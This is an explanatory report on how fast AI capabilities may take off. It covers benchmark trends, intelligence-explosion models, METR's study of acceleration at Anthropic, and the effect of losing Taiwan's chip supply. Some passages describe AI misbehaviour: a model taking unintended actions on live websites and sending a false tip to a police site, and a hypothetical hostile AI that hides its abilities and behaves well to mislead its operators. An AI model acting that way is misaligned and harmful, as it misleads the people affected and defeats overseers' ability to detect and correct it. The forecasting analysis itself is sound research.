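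Test scores show how much time passes between weak systems and strong ones. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two slightly older models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Companies have therefore had useful intermediate systems, as expected in a slow takeoff, but only months to get used to each one.

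Progress on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 was even quicker. The best models scored under 1 percent in March 2026, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent. Steady progress can produce a rise like this because most tests cover a narrow range of difficulty. Models fail nearly every question until they reach that range, then pass through it quickly. A rapid rise on one test is therefore poor evidence of a sudden jump in ability, but so many rapid rises in a single year do show that steady progress is fast.

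### Accidents and laws

Small accidents have begun to appear. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In one case a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam. Anthropic later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A minor failure led a developer to change its practice before a similar one did serious harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip, so a slow takeoff doesn't guarantee that people will notice accidents in time to learn from them.

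Governments have started to respond, but slowly. In November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it. Later that month the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a global framework within a year. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so on their forecast the framework could arrive after the system it most needs to cover.

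Christiano expected visible upheaval to make people take AI seriously. Yudkowsky thought alarm would not lead to useful action, citing Covid, when rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had secured their own supplies. As of 2026, events have been closer to what Yudkowsky expected, although AI has not yet caused anything like the upheaval Christiano had in mind.

### Why a fast finish is still possible

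Large early effects show that weaker AI is useful, but they are little help in predicting how long the last stage will take, because a self-reinforcing process produces most of its gains near the end.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, that AI was making programmers at leading labs twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. If that continued, programmers would work at three times their normal speed in January 2027, five times in June, nine times in November 2027 and 17 times in April 2028. A month later they would reach 20 times, the level at which Kokotajlo expects AI to automate coding completely. The growth would be smooth and everyone in the lab would see the change coming, but more than half of the total gain would arrive in the last six or seven months.

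Davidson expects a short gap between AGI and superintelligence for a similar reason. By the time a lab has trained AGI, it can run enough copies to multiply the labour going into software research more than tenfold, and he expects the next doubling of software quality to take a month or less.

Delays in adopting AI could make the last stage of takeoff feel even faster. A hospital or bank may take years to adopt a new system, but an AI lab can use one in its own research the day it is ready. Davidson thinks the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to the economy and AI being able to kill everyone could be many years shorter than the model implies. The dangerous system could even come first.

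In August Lifland and colleagues changed their model to include the time it takes to train a new AI after researchers find a better method, which made extremely short takeoffs less likely. They also judged that the world was moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027*, their scenario of a rapid takeoff. By November they estimated that AI's boost to research at Anthropic was five months ahead of that scenario, and they put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their main reason for predicting a fast takeoff was the early effects of AI, which Christiano would expect in a slow takeoff.

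### What gradual change would make safer

A slow takeoff gives developers more chances to find and fix faults, companies time to learn which jobs AI does badly, and regulators time to see which rules work. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the strongest version of this case, which its authors found more persuasive than they had expected.

All of this helps only with faults that weaker systems share with stronger ones and also reveal. A hostile AI that was hiding its abilities, as Yudkowsky fears, would behave well, and its operators would conclude that their training had worked. Several years of good behaviour would make them more confident even though the danger had not decreased.

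Davidson points out that for any given difficulty of building AGI, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner, because useful weaker systems attract money and help with the research. This leaves people less time to prepare before the takeoff, though they get more time during it.

A slow takeoff would also mean a longer period in which many developers have powerful AI. If each developer had a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year, independently of the others, ten developers working for five years would have about a 64 percent chance of causing at least one. Better safety methods could lower the yearly risk, but competition could raise it, since a company that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to one that does not.

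Keeping control of AI would also be difficult in Christiano's world, even if no single system ever seized power. Growth of 50 percent a year would put millions of people out of work and shift the balance of power between states within a few years, which could tempt a government that was falling behind to attack while it still could. Companies and armies would hand more decisions to AI because their rivals had done so. Hospitals, banks and power grids might depend so heavily on a widely used model that switching it off would be a disaster, even if someone discovered a serious fault in it.

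## Whether AI can speed up its own research without more compute

The argument for a gradual takeoff assumes that finding better algorithms takes chips as well as ideas. AI that does research could make that assumption false. Better software would make the AI a more productive researcher, it would find still better software, and progress could keep accelerating on the chips a lab already had. The pace of progress would then no longer depend on chip production and investment.

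Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that soon after AI can do all the work of developing AI, a lab could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which would immediately speed up research. Whether research then kept accelerating would depend on two opposing effects. Each improvement gives the lab more research labour, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last.

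### When one improvement pays for the next

Suppose AI does all of a lab's research on a fixed number of chips. Let *A* be the quality of the lab's software, measured by how much research those chips can do, and let *Q* be all the research done so far. The returns to research effort, *r*, are the number of times *A* doubles each time *Q* doubles, so *A* ∝ *Q*^*r*. The time between doublings follows in three steps:

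1. Doubling *A* requires *Q* to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of software quality therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before.
2. After each doubling, the same chips do research twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1, even though AI is doing all the research. Each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the last if *r* is 1.2, and 19 percent more if *r* is 0.8.

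Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort, usually measured by number of staff, has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates. Ho and Whitfill produced the estimate for language models and the higher estimate for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden produced the lower vision estimate, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho produced the one for chess. The last column below shows how long software would take to improve about a thousandfold (ten doublings) if the first doubling took three months.

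| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% less time | 10 months |
| Computer vision (higher) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% less time | 17 months |
| Computer vision (lower) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% less time | 19 months |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% more time | 62 months |

At exactly *r* = 1, ten doublings would take 30 months. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, so the data support acceleration but do not establish it. They probably also make an explosion look more likely than it is, because labs were adding chips for experiments during the same years, and counting only staff attributes some of the progress from those chips to people.

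The formula also assumes that *r* is constant, although software cannot go on improving forever. It assumes that people no longer hold up any part of the work, that a lab can use each improvement immediately, that many mediocre AI researchers can replace a few excellent ones, and that the researchers never run short of experiments.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if all this held and *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, research would go ten times as fast as it does today within about 18 months of full automation. The paper's many authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They consider an intelligence explosion possible but call the evidence preliminary.

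### Experiments on a fixed number of chips

Testing research ideas requires chips. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output is √(labour × experiments). When software quality doubles, the AI workforce doubles, but the same chips can run only as many experiments as before, so research becomes 1.41 times as fast rather than twice as fast. Each software doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last, or 26 percent longer at *r* = 1.2. Under these assumptions, progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2.

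Better software can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If every doubling halves the compute for a useful experiment, the lab can run twice as many, and the dividing line returns to *r* = 1. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past, and they think this could keep an explosion going. The benefit disappears if experiments must grow with the largest models to be informative.

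Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested both possibilities in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the two have equal weights, 100 times as much labour on the same chips produces 30 times as much research when the elasticity is 2, 10 times as much when it is 1, and slightly less than twice as much when it is 0.5.

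Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily research labour can replace compute, and got opposite answers from two ways of counting compute. Labour could readily replace compute when they counted all research compute alike, which would allow an intelligence explosion. It could hardly replace compute when they counted only how many experiments near the size of the largest models the compute could run. In that case, AI researchers on a fixed number of chips would soon have more ideas than they could test.

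Data from four companies over about a decade cannot show which count is right. Many past advances helped large models much more than small ones, which suggests that small experiments miss some advances. But researchers have long predicted how well a large model will do by training a series of small ones, and AI researchers might get better at this. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They suggest that policymakers consider requiring labs to report to governments and outside auditors, including on how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI research labour.

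Training time also limits how quickly a lab can produce new models. A large run can last three months or more, so a lab that trains each generation from scratch gets at most four a year, however many researchers it has. It can improve an existing model between runs or shorten the runs by training more efficiently, but nobody has measured how much either method can speed up progress.

### Two conditions instead of one

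The simple formula would be a good guide if a lab could replace its best scientist with enough mediocre ones. Tadepalli, who works at the policy research centre GovAI, thinks this is implausible, because no number of first-year students would have come up with OpenAI's original GPT models. His model therefore separates two kinds of progress that the single number *r* combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

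Efficiency and capability both have to improve. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the lab still waits for people to do the rest. Capability gains alone let AI do more kinds of work, but the lab has to spread the same chips, and so the same amount of AI labour, over more tasks.

Technology in the model advances according to nearly the same equation as in the model of compute slowdowns, with λ again measuring how much extra research helps and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. Three more quantities determine the result. As technology advances by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. The last quantity, σ, measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others. With chips and staff fixed, an explosion requires both of these conditions:

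- Efficiency: λη / β > 1
- Capability: λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

Each ratio, like *r*, is the number of times a quantity doubles when cumulative research doubles, and progress depends on the smaller ratio. The quantity is the supply of AI labour for the efficiency ratio, and the limit that human-only tasks put on research for the capability ratio. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, unlimited AI labour could raise research output about sixfold when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90 percent.

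Tadepalli estimates the efficiency ratio by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by that of research staff, 0.86 a year, which gives 1.07. (These are exponential rates, so 0.92 means about 2.5-fold growth a year.) The capability estimate uses METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. If research tasks have a similar spread, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. Tadepalli removes the part of horizon growth that came from more compute and gets a capability ratio of 3.45, well above 1.

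Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with varied inputs:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli chose the ranges of the inputs to span the published evidence, so the 49 percent is not a probability of an explosion. The more useful result is that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of simulations. It is also the input that researchers know least about. By one estimate, AI needs about 9 percent less compute each year for the same result, and by another it needs less than a third as much as the year before. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

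Faster growth in METR's time horizon therefore barely changes these odds, because it raises the ratio that was already high enough. News that models had become much cheaper to run would change them more.

The model has no term for experiments, which makes an explosion look more likely than it is, and so it gives no evidence about whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop one. It can also represent AI becoming much better than people at choosing research directions only as an ordinary gain in efficiency, which makes an explosion look less likely than it is.

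### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Models like these rely on data from a time when AI did little of the research. The best evidence about what happens when AI does more is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. According to an extract in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic let the team see data on each stage of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

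METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to tasks with a clear goal that a computer can grade.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

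When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Which explanation is right matters because a 1.4-fold speedup would be modest, while a doubling would be dramatic.

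According to Mowshowitz, including the newest unreleased models also raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could more easily believe that one strong model had beaten the trend while progress otherwise continued as before.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, though it considered this highly uncertain and thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025. It also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

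METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might. Chan and colleagues report, using Anthropic's own figures, that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs regularly publish figures like these, along with how they allocate compute.

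Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the key evidence, saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which someone would need to judge whether an explosion is possible. According to METR, some of this material was also open to more than one interpretation, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

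METR took no payment for the study, but it disclosed that one team member had a conflict of interest, having turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict therefore reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

In a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, in METR's view, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

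### AI labour or extra chips

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which leaves experiment compute as a possible explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. Tadepalli argues in a November post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, that experiment compute accounts for a large part of it.

The post uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers four times as productive but compute for experiments stays the same, software progress speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times. But researchers who produce four times as many ideas need more experiments to test them, so the lab has a strong reason to give them more chips. If it gives them four times as many, progress speeds up fourfold, with AI labour accounting for 55 percent of the speedup and chips for 45 percent. Applying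 that 55 percent share to METR's figure of 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI.

Only the part of a speedup that comes from AI labour would continue if labs stopped getting more chips. If a lab doubles its pace by using AI and running many more experiments, the result shows that AI and compute work well together, but not that AI can speed up research without more compute.

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But steady fourfold annual growth would not make progress accelerate, because the earlier pace of progress already reflected that growth. For Tadepalli to be right, the compute that Anthropic used for experiments must have started growing faster than before.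 That was hard in mid-2026, when chips were scarce and customers were competing for them. Tadepalli's 44 percent estimate of AI's share assumes that Anthropic increased its compute for experiments in full proportion to AI's help, so it is better read as a low estimate than a central one.

### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

If AI labour did cause most of the acceleration, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the increase by working backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material.

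If effective compute grew twice as fast while training compute grew no faster than before, algorithmic progress must have more than doubled its pace. Suppose algorithms used to contribute two units of progress a year and training compute one. To double the total from three to six, algorithms would have to contribute five, or 2.5 times as much as before. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration was and how much of it AI caused.

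Researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms, and experiments are another. If the two matter equally and experiments do not speed up, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, because the labour needed grows with the square of the speed-up.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. A lab has to keep increasing its research labour just to hold the new pace, and Anthropic cannot hire people fast enough to do that. AI's help must therefore have grown since the acceleration began. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes researchers about ten times as fast, so that each does ten days of work in a day. This is different from giving each researcher ten assistants, who would get in one another's way.

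Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold from the company's internal models, which matches the estimate but supports it only weakly. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and its framing, and METR's own research has shown that people find it hard to judge such speed-ups accurately.

The tenfold figure also depends on whether Anthropic increased its compute for experiments in step with AI's help. If it did, as Tadepalli thinks likely, the squaring is unnecessary and the figure before the final step is two to three instead of four to nine. The size of the acceleration also matters. With METR's 1.4-fold figure for all developers, the same steps give algorithms that improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast and researchers who are about three times as productive. AI would still help researchers a great deal, but there would be less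 evidence that a runaway process had begun.

If Cotra is right, however, the result is also evidence about compute bottlenecks. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of algorithmic research, so AI labour could not have made it two and a half or three times as fast without a matching increase in experiments.

Cotra believes that the acceleration has already crossed a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it might reach the threshold "imminently". Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if each gain in speed leads to the next.

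### Forecasts after the study

The result surprised many specialists. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The AI Futures Project calculates that METR's findings imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of its forecasting model.

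Lifland and colleagues therefore tried several ways of predicting when a lab will have a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
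| Keep only runs of the full model that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 (median) |

The full model gives the earliest date because it includes AI speeding up its own development, which most of the simpler methods leave out. Its date moves later when its runs must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

Most of these methods rely on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates are too early. The result had less than a 4 percent chance under the old model, which could mean that the model, the measurement, or both were wrong. Lifland and colleagues assume that the measurement is roughly right but are not yet sure where the model failed.

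Christiano, whose 2018 essay made the case for slow takeoff, now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. If it came that soon, takeoff would almost certainly be fast by his own output test. But he had always thought a fast takeoff was possible, and he still considers a longer wait more likely.

### Evidence against a runaway loop

Google DeepMind's experience has been different from Anthropic's. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, beat the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to extra compute and investment in its organisation.

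A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, gave AI more credit. In an interview published on 29 November, which The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. AI may have started to help much more that autumn, when DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, or he may not have meant a measurable acceleration. The October report is stronger evidence because it rests on an index, although DeepMind compiled that index itself and no outside group has studied the lab as METR studied Anthropic.

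Both labs' results could be accurate. Anthropic may have automated more of its research, or work that AI does badly may have held DeepMind back. But if AI that can write most of a lab's code were enough to set off an explosion, DeepMind should have seen some sign of it by October.

A new method can also speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models. METR's baseline already includes the first reasoning models, so they don't easily explain the later doubling. Another advance could explain it, but the redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell.

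Ege Erdil, who helped estimate *r* for chess, puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 20 percent. Chess software improved for decades, though each gain took more effort than the last. But chess is a narrow field, and there may be many more ways to improve language models.

Other sceptics doubt that AI's measured abilities translate into research. Naam found much shorter time horizons in companies' own data than in METR's trend, which is a problem for any forecast that converts time horizons into automated research, including Tadepalli's capability estimate. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to improve itself, but with losses at each step. Parallel agents repeat one another's work, and a change that raises one test score may not improve the finished model. Each additional agent would then contribute less, which means a lower *r* in the formula.

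In Bodkin's model, AI takes over easily checked research work early, but an intelligence explosion is delayed until AI also catches up in research judgement, which is hard to check. An AI can practise writing faster code millions of times because a computer can time the result. It gets far less practice at deciding which project should get a month on the lab's chips, because the answer arrives weeks later and nobody learns what the rejected projects would have achieved.

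METR's result is consistent with both this view and the early stage of an explosion, because it covers only tasks that a computer can grade. The two views lead to different predictions for 2027. If judgement is the obstacle, Anthropic's pace should level off once AI does most of the checkable work. If Lifland and colleagues are right, it should rise well beyond double within months, and the lab should no longer need people to choose its experiments by the end of 2027.

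## What losing Taiwan's chips would do

Losing the supply of new chips would slow a takeoff only a little if AI can speed up its own research using the chips labs already have. If research needs ever more experiments, the loss could lengthen a takeoff by years. The clearest ways to lose access to new chips are a blockade or invasion of Taiwan, or a failure of the island's energy supply.

### Why so much depends on one island

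Taiwan makes more than 90 percent of the world's leading-edge chips, according to Thornhill's *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* (2026). AI chips are even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) reports that one company, TSMC, handles nearly all leading-edge chipmaking and packaging in Taiwan. Taiwan's Central News Agency, summarising a New York Times report in June 2026, also wrote that TSMC does almost all advanced packaging. Even if a factory elsewhere could make the processors, it would therefore still need somewhere to join them to their memory.

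Switching to another brand of AI chip would not help. The technology analyst Ben Thompson points out in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* that TSMC makes Nvidia's chips as well as the ones Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. OpenAI also chose TSMC to make its first chip. Nvidia's new Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

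Energy is a weak point because Taiwan gets roughly 30 to 40 percent of its electricity from natural gas, which arrives by ship. In spring 2026 the war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and raised gas prices in Asia by about 70 percent. Epoch AI expected the chip factories to keep running. TSMC's electricity cost about $3 billion in 2024, less than 3 percent of its revenue, so power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten production.

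A blockade is different because Taiwan could not import gas at any price. TSMC uses about 8 percent of Taiwan's electricity. If every gas-fired power plant stopped, the remaining plants would still produce about eight times what TSMC needs, so the government could keep the factories running by cutting off other users. But the factories also need imported chemicals and machine parts. Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, warned in July that an energy disruption in Taiwan could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economics ministry dismissed the concern, as Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026) reports.

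### What other factories could supply

TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, published early in 2026, notes that these are only a portion of the company's output and go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the new American factories will make a meaningful difference in time, partly because of shortages of labour and water.

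Intel and Samsung also make advanced chips, but Nvidia could not quickly switch to them, because each manufacturer builds its transistors differently and getting a chip to work on a new process takes years. A 2025 simulation, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, assumes that American and Chinese factories together could supply 10 percent or less of the former world total. That figure is a guess, though it seems reasonable for the first year or two.

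Estimates of the recovery time vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report estimating that other firms would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion in which global processor output stays at "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". The short estimate looks optimistic, since TSMC's chief executive says a new factory takes two to three years to build. The long estimate may be too pessimistic for AI, because it covers all processors and AI companies could outbid most other buyers for whatever the surviving factories made.

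The effect would depend largely on how the supply stops. A blockade that ended after six months might leave the factories and their staff intact. A war could destroy the factories and scatter the engineers, whose experience is a large part of TSMC's advantage. Staff at new factories would then have to learn how to get enough working chips from each wafer, which could take much longer than putting up the buildings.

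### Official and expert assessments

American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that China does not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and has no fixed timetable for unification. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying that Chinese officials know an invasion would be "extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure". According to Focus Taiwan, China would prefer to gain control without fighting, but it keeps the option of force and is steadily building the means to use it.

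Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reports that in late 2025, a few months before that assessment, the Pentagon described China as preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. The two assessments are compatible because the Pentagon was describing China's future capability, not its intention to invade.

China could also cut off the chips without invading. In July the American senator Tammy Duckworth warned that China might choose an economic blockade in 2028. On the prediction site Manifold, traders at one point put the chance of an invasion at about 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, which reports these odds, says that the first figure is perhaps a bit high and that the markets probably do not count blockades.

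### After deliveries stop

Little would visibly change at first, because chips already sold would keep reaching data centres for some months. At the end of 2025, about a fifth of the chips sold were not yet running. If a similar share were waiting when Taiwan's chips were lost, the stock of running chips could still grow by about a quarter.

After that the stock would shrink slowly as chips failed. Suppose it would have grown 2.2-fold a year, somewhat below the recent rate, but instead loses 10 percent a year:

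| Years after the cut-off | Stock if growth had continued | Stock after the cut-off | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 220 | 90 | 41% |
| 2 | 484 | 81 | 17% |
| 3 | 1,065 | 73 | 7% |

After two years the stock is about one sixth of what it would have been (81 / 484, with the original stock set at 100), even though four fifths of the original chips still work. Nearly all of the gap comes from chips that were never made. If factories elsewhere supplied a tenth of the previous year's deliveries, the stock after two years would be 91 instead of 81, or a little under a fifth of what it would have been.

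A single lab could do better or worse than the world as a whole. The leading labs use only a minority of the world's AI chips, so one with enough money could keep growing for a while by renting chips away from other companies. Each lab would also have to choose between its customers and its research. Take a lab with a million chips, half of them for research. Without a cut-off, it would have had 2.42 million research chips after two years. With one, and no extra rentals, it would have 810,000 chips in total:

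| Share of chips serving customers | Research chips after two years | Compared with no cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 243,000 | One tenth |
| 50% | 405,000 | One sixth |
| 10% | 729,000 | Three tenths |

A lab that needs money might choose the first row, because it could charge customers far more when chips are scarce, while a lab with government backing might choose the last row.

Work on algorithms would continue in every case, because researchers would still have almost as many chips for experiments as on the day deliveries stopped. If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, effective compute for training would grow about 2.7-fold a year (3 × 0.9) instead of 6.6-fold (3 × 2.2). That pace of algorithmic improvement probably would not last long, since the number of experiments would no longer be growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a model that rules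 out a software intelligence explosion, and in that model progress would gradually slow toward zero.

### Takeoff on a tenth of the compute

A 2026 analysis using a modified version of the AI Futures Model estimates that a company that lost nine tenths of its research compute would take about six times as long to progress between two milestones. That is the median estimate, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. In the model, the company spreads the cut evenly over its experiments, AI researchers and final training runs.

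The analysis changes how the model counts effective compute. Other takeoff models multiply all the training compute a lab has ever used by the quality of its current algorithms, as though a new method could improve training runs that finished years ago. Here effective compute, *E*, builds up only as the lab trains:

d*E*/d*t* = *T* × *S*

*T* is the computing the lab does for training each year, and *S* is the efficiency of its software. If *T* falls to a tenth, the lab still has its best model, so *E* does not fall, but it grows only a tenth as fast. The growth rate then partly recovers, because software keeps improving while *E* hardly rises, so each month's training adds more relative to what the lab already has. The recovery ends when *E* and *S* grow at the same rate.

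The lasting slowdown, *N*, follows from comparing the reduced lab with an unreduced one at the same level of ability:

1. With the same *E*, progress is *N* times slower if *T* × *S* is *N* times smaller. The reduced lab has a tenth of the *T*, so its software must be 10/*N* times as good as the other lab's.
2. Better software is harder to improve further. Software grows at a rate proportional to research effort divided by *S*^β, where β again measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If the cut divides research effort by *k*, software grows *k* × (10/*N*)^β times more slowly.
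3. Software and effective compute grow at the same rate, so this slowdown must also equal *N*. Solving for it gives *N* = (*k* × 10^β)^(1/(1+β)).

If a tenth of the compute leaves a quarter of the research effort, *k* is 4. If β is also 1, the slowdown *N* is √40, or about 6.3. If ideas barely became harder to find, the slowdown would be close to *k*. If they became harder to find extremely quickly, it would approach the full factor of ten, because software could not make up for any of the missing chips.

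The analysis treats AI progress as one continuous training run. Labs sometimes have to start a new model from scratch, which takes far longer with a tenth of the chips, so the slowdown would probably be somewhat larger. The analysis also assumes that research effort responds to compute in the same proportion across the tenfold range. The estimate of how strong that response is comes from polling AI researchers, and most of the uncertainty in the result comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

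The sixfold figure is a poor fit for a blockade of Taiwan. It compares a lab that loses 90 percent of its compute with one whose compute is frozen, and a blockade would be much closer to the freeze. In the example above, the world has 19 percent fewer chips after two years than on the first day. A sixfold slowdown would be a better guide to what happens if someone bombs the data centres or a government confiscates most of the chips.

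A simpler estimate from a forum discussion covers only algorithmic progress. Cutting compute to a fifth would slow that progress by a factor of about 2 with human researchers, and about 3.5 once AI does all the research. With human researchers, research speed varies roughly with the square root of compute, and √5 is about 2.2. A poll of researchers gave a slightly weaker dependence on compute, for a slowdown of 2.0.

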